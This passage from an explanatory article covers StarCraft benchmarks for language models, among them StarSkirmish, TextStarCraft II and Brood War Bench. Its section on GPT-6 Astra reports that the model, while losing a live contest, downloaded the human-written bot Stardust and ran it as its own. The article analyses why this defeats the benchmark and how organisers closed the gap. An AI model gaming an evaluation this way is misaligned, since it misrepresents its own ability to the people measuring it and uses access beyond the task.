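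These limits make the test easier to run and its results easier to compare, and an hour would hardly be enough for three races. But they also limit what a high score could show. A bot could beat all 13 opponents and still do badly at AIIDE. And since none of the opponents has a recent, published record against people of known rank, even a perfect score wouldn't show how well the bot plays against people.

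### GPT-6 Astra and Stardust

StarSkirmish also runs a live contest that viewers can watch. On 2 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra's entry was losing to human-made bots, including Pluto, when the model downloaded Stardust and ran it in place of its own bot. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that McPheeters restored the model's earlier code and let it continue.

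Kotzer's headline attributes the swap to frustration. A simpler explanation is that the model copied a very strong bot because that was the quickest way to win more games. Human entrants had done something similar with Locutus in 2018.

The result would have been worthless as a measure of the model's ability, because a win rate measures the program that plays, whoever wrote it. An exact copy of Stardust would have scored 100 on the version 0.1 scale, but that score would have reflected Nielsen's work. Version 0.2 prevents such downloads by giving the models no internet access. A model might still reproduce published code from its training data, so organisers have to inspect the source code as well as the results to judge what the model can write.

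Accounts of what happened next differ. According to Kotzer, McPheeters said within hours that the model could now beat top bots. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes him asking on the Sunday whether Astra could avoid going "0 — 1000", and answering two hours later that it could not. The two remarks may refer to different opponents. Version 0.2, published eleven days later with a stated method, is better evidence than either remark.

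### Models that play the game themselves

Other tests have the language model give orders during the game. TextStarCraft II describes the state of a StarCraft II game in words and lets the model choose among high-level actions, while ordinary code carries them out. Orak includes StarCraft II among its dozen video games, and a 2026 contest used MicroRTS, the small game made for research. Such tests measure planning under time pressure more directly than StarSkirmish does. But they tend to simplify the game, for example by offering only one race or a short list of actions, and a win may depend a good deal on the code that carries out the model's orders.

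Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* reports 171 matches in which models played Brood War against each other. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's coding program Codex at a very high reasoning setting, won all 18 of its games while giving about 13 orders a minute. Even so, Swerdlow judged that none of the models played above beginner level, and that a beginner who built defensive cannons in the enemy's base would have beaten every one of them, though he did not run that match. Astra won every game even though it could not defend against simple attacks, which illustrates that a model's rank among other models is a poor measure of how well it plays.

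Time was a large part of the problem. Some models treated the game as if the players took turns, and lost units while still reasoning. In one match Grok 4.6 gave six batches of orders in 43 minutes and never built a combat unit. A model that writes a bot does its thinking beforehand, and the finished program can react on every frame. This is probably much of the reason models did much better at writing bots than at playing, although the two tests used different opponents.

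Swerdlow also found that Codex often created separate assistants for the economy, army production and army control, and that these exchanged little information. The army assistant sent each new unit straight into an attack, without information about the larger force the others were planning. In Brood War, Skynet had wasted its Zealots against Vinyals in the same way in 2011. When Swerdlow helped direct Codex, it planned its attacks much better and its assistants worked together. He gives no win rates for those games, but they come close to the missing experiment in which a person chooses the plan and the program's separate parts carry it out.
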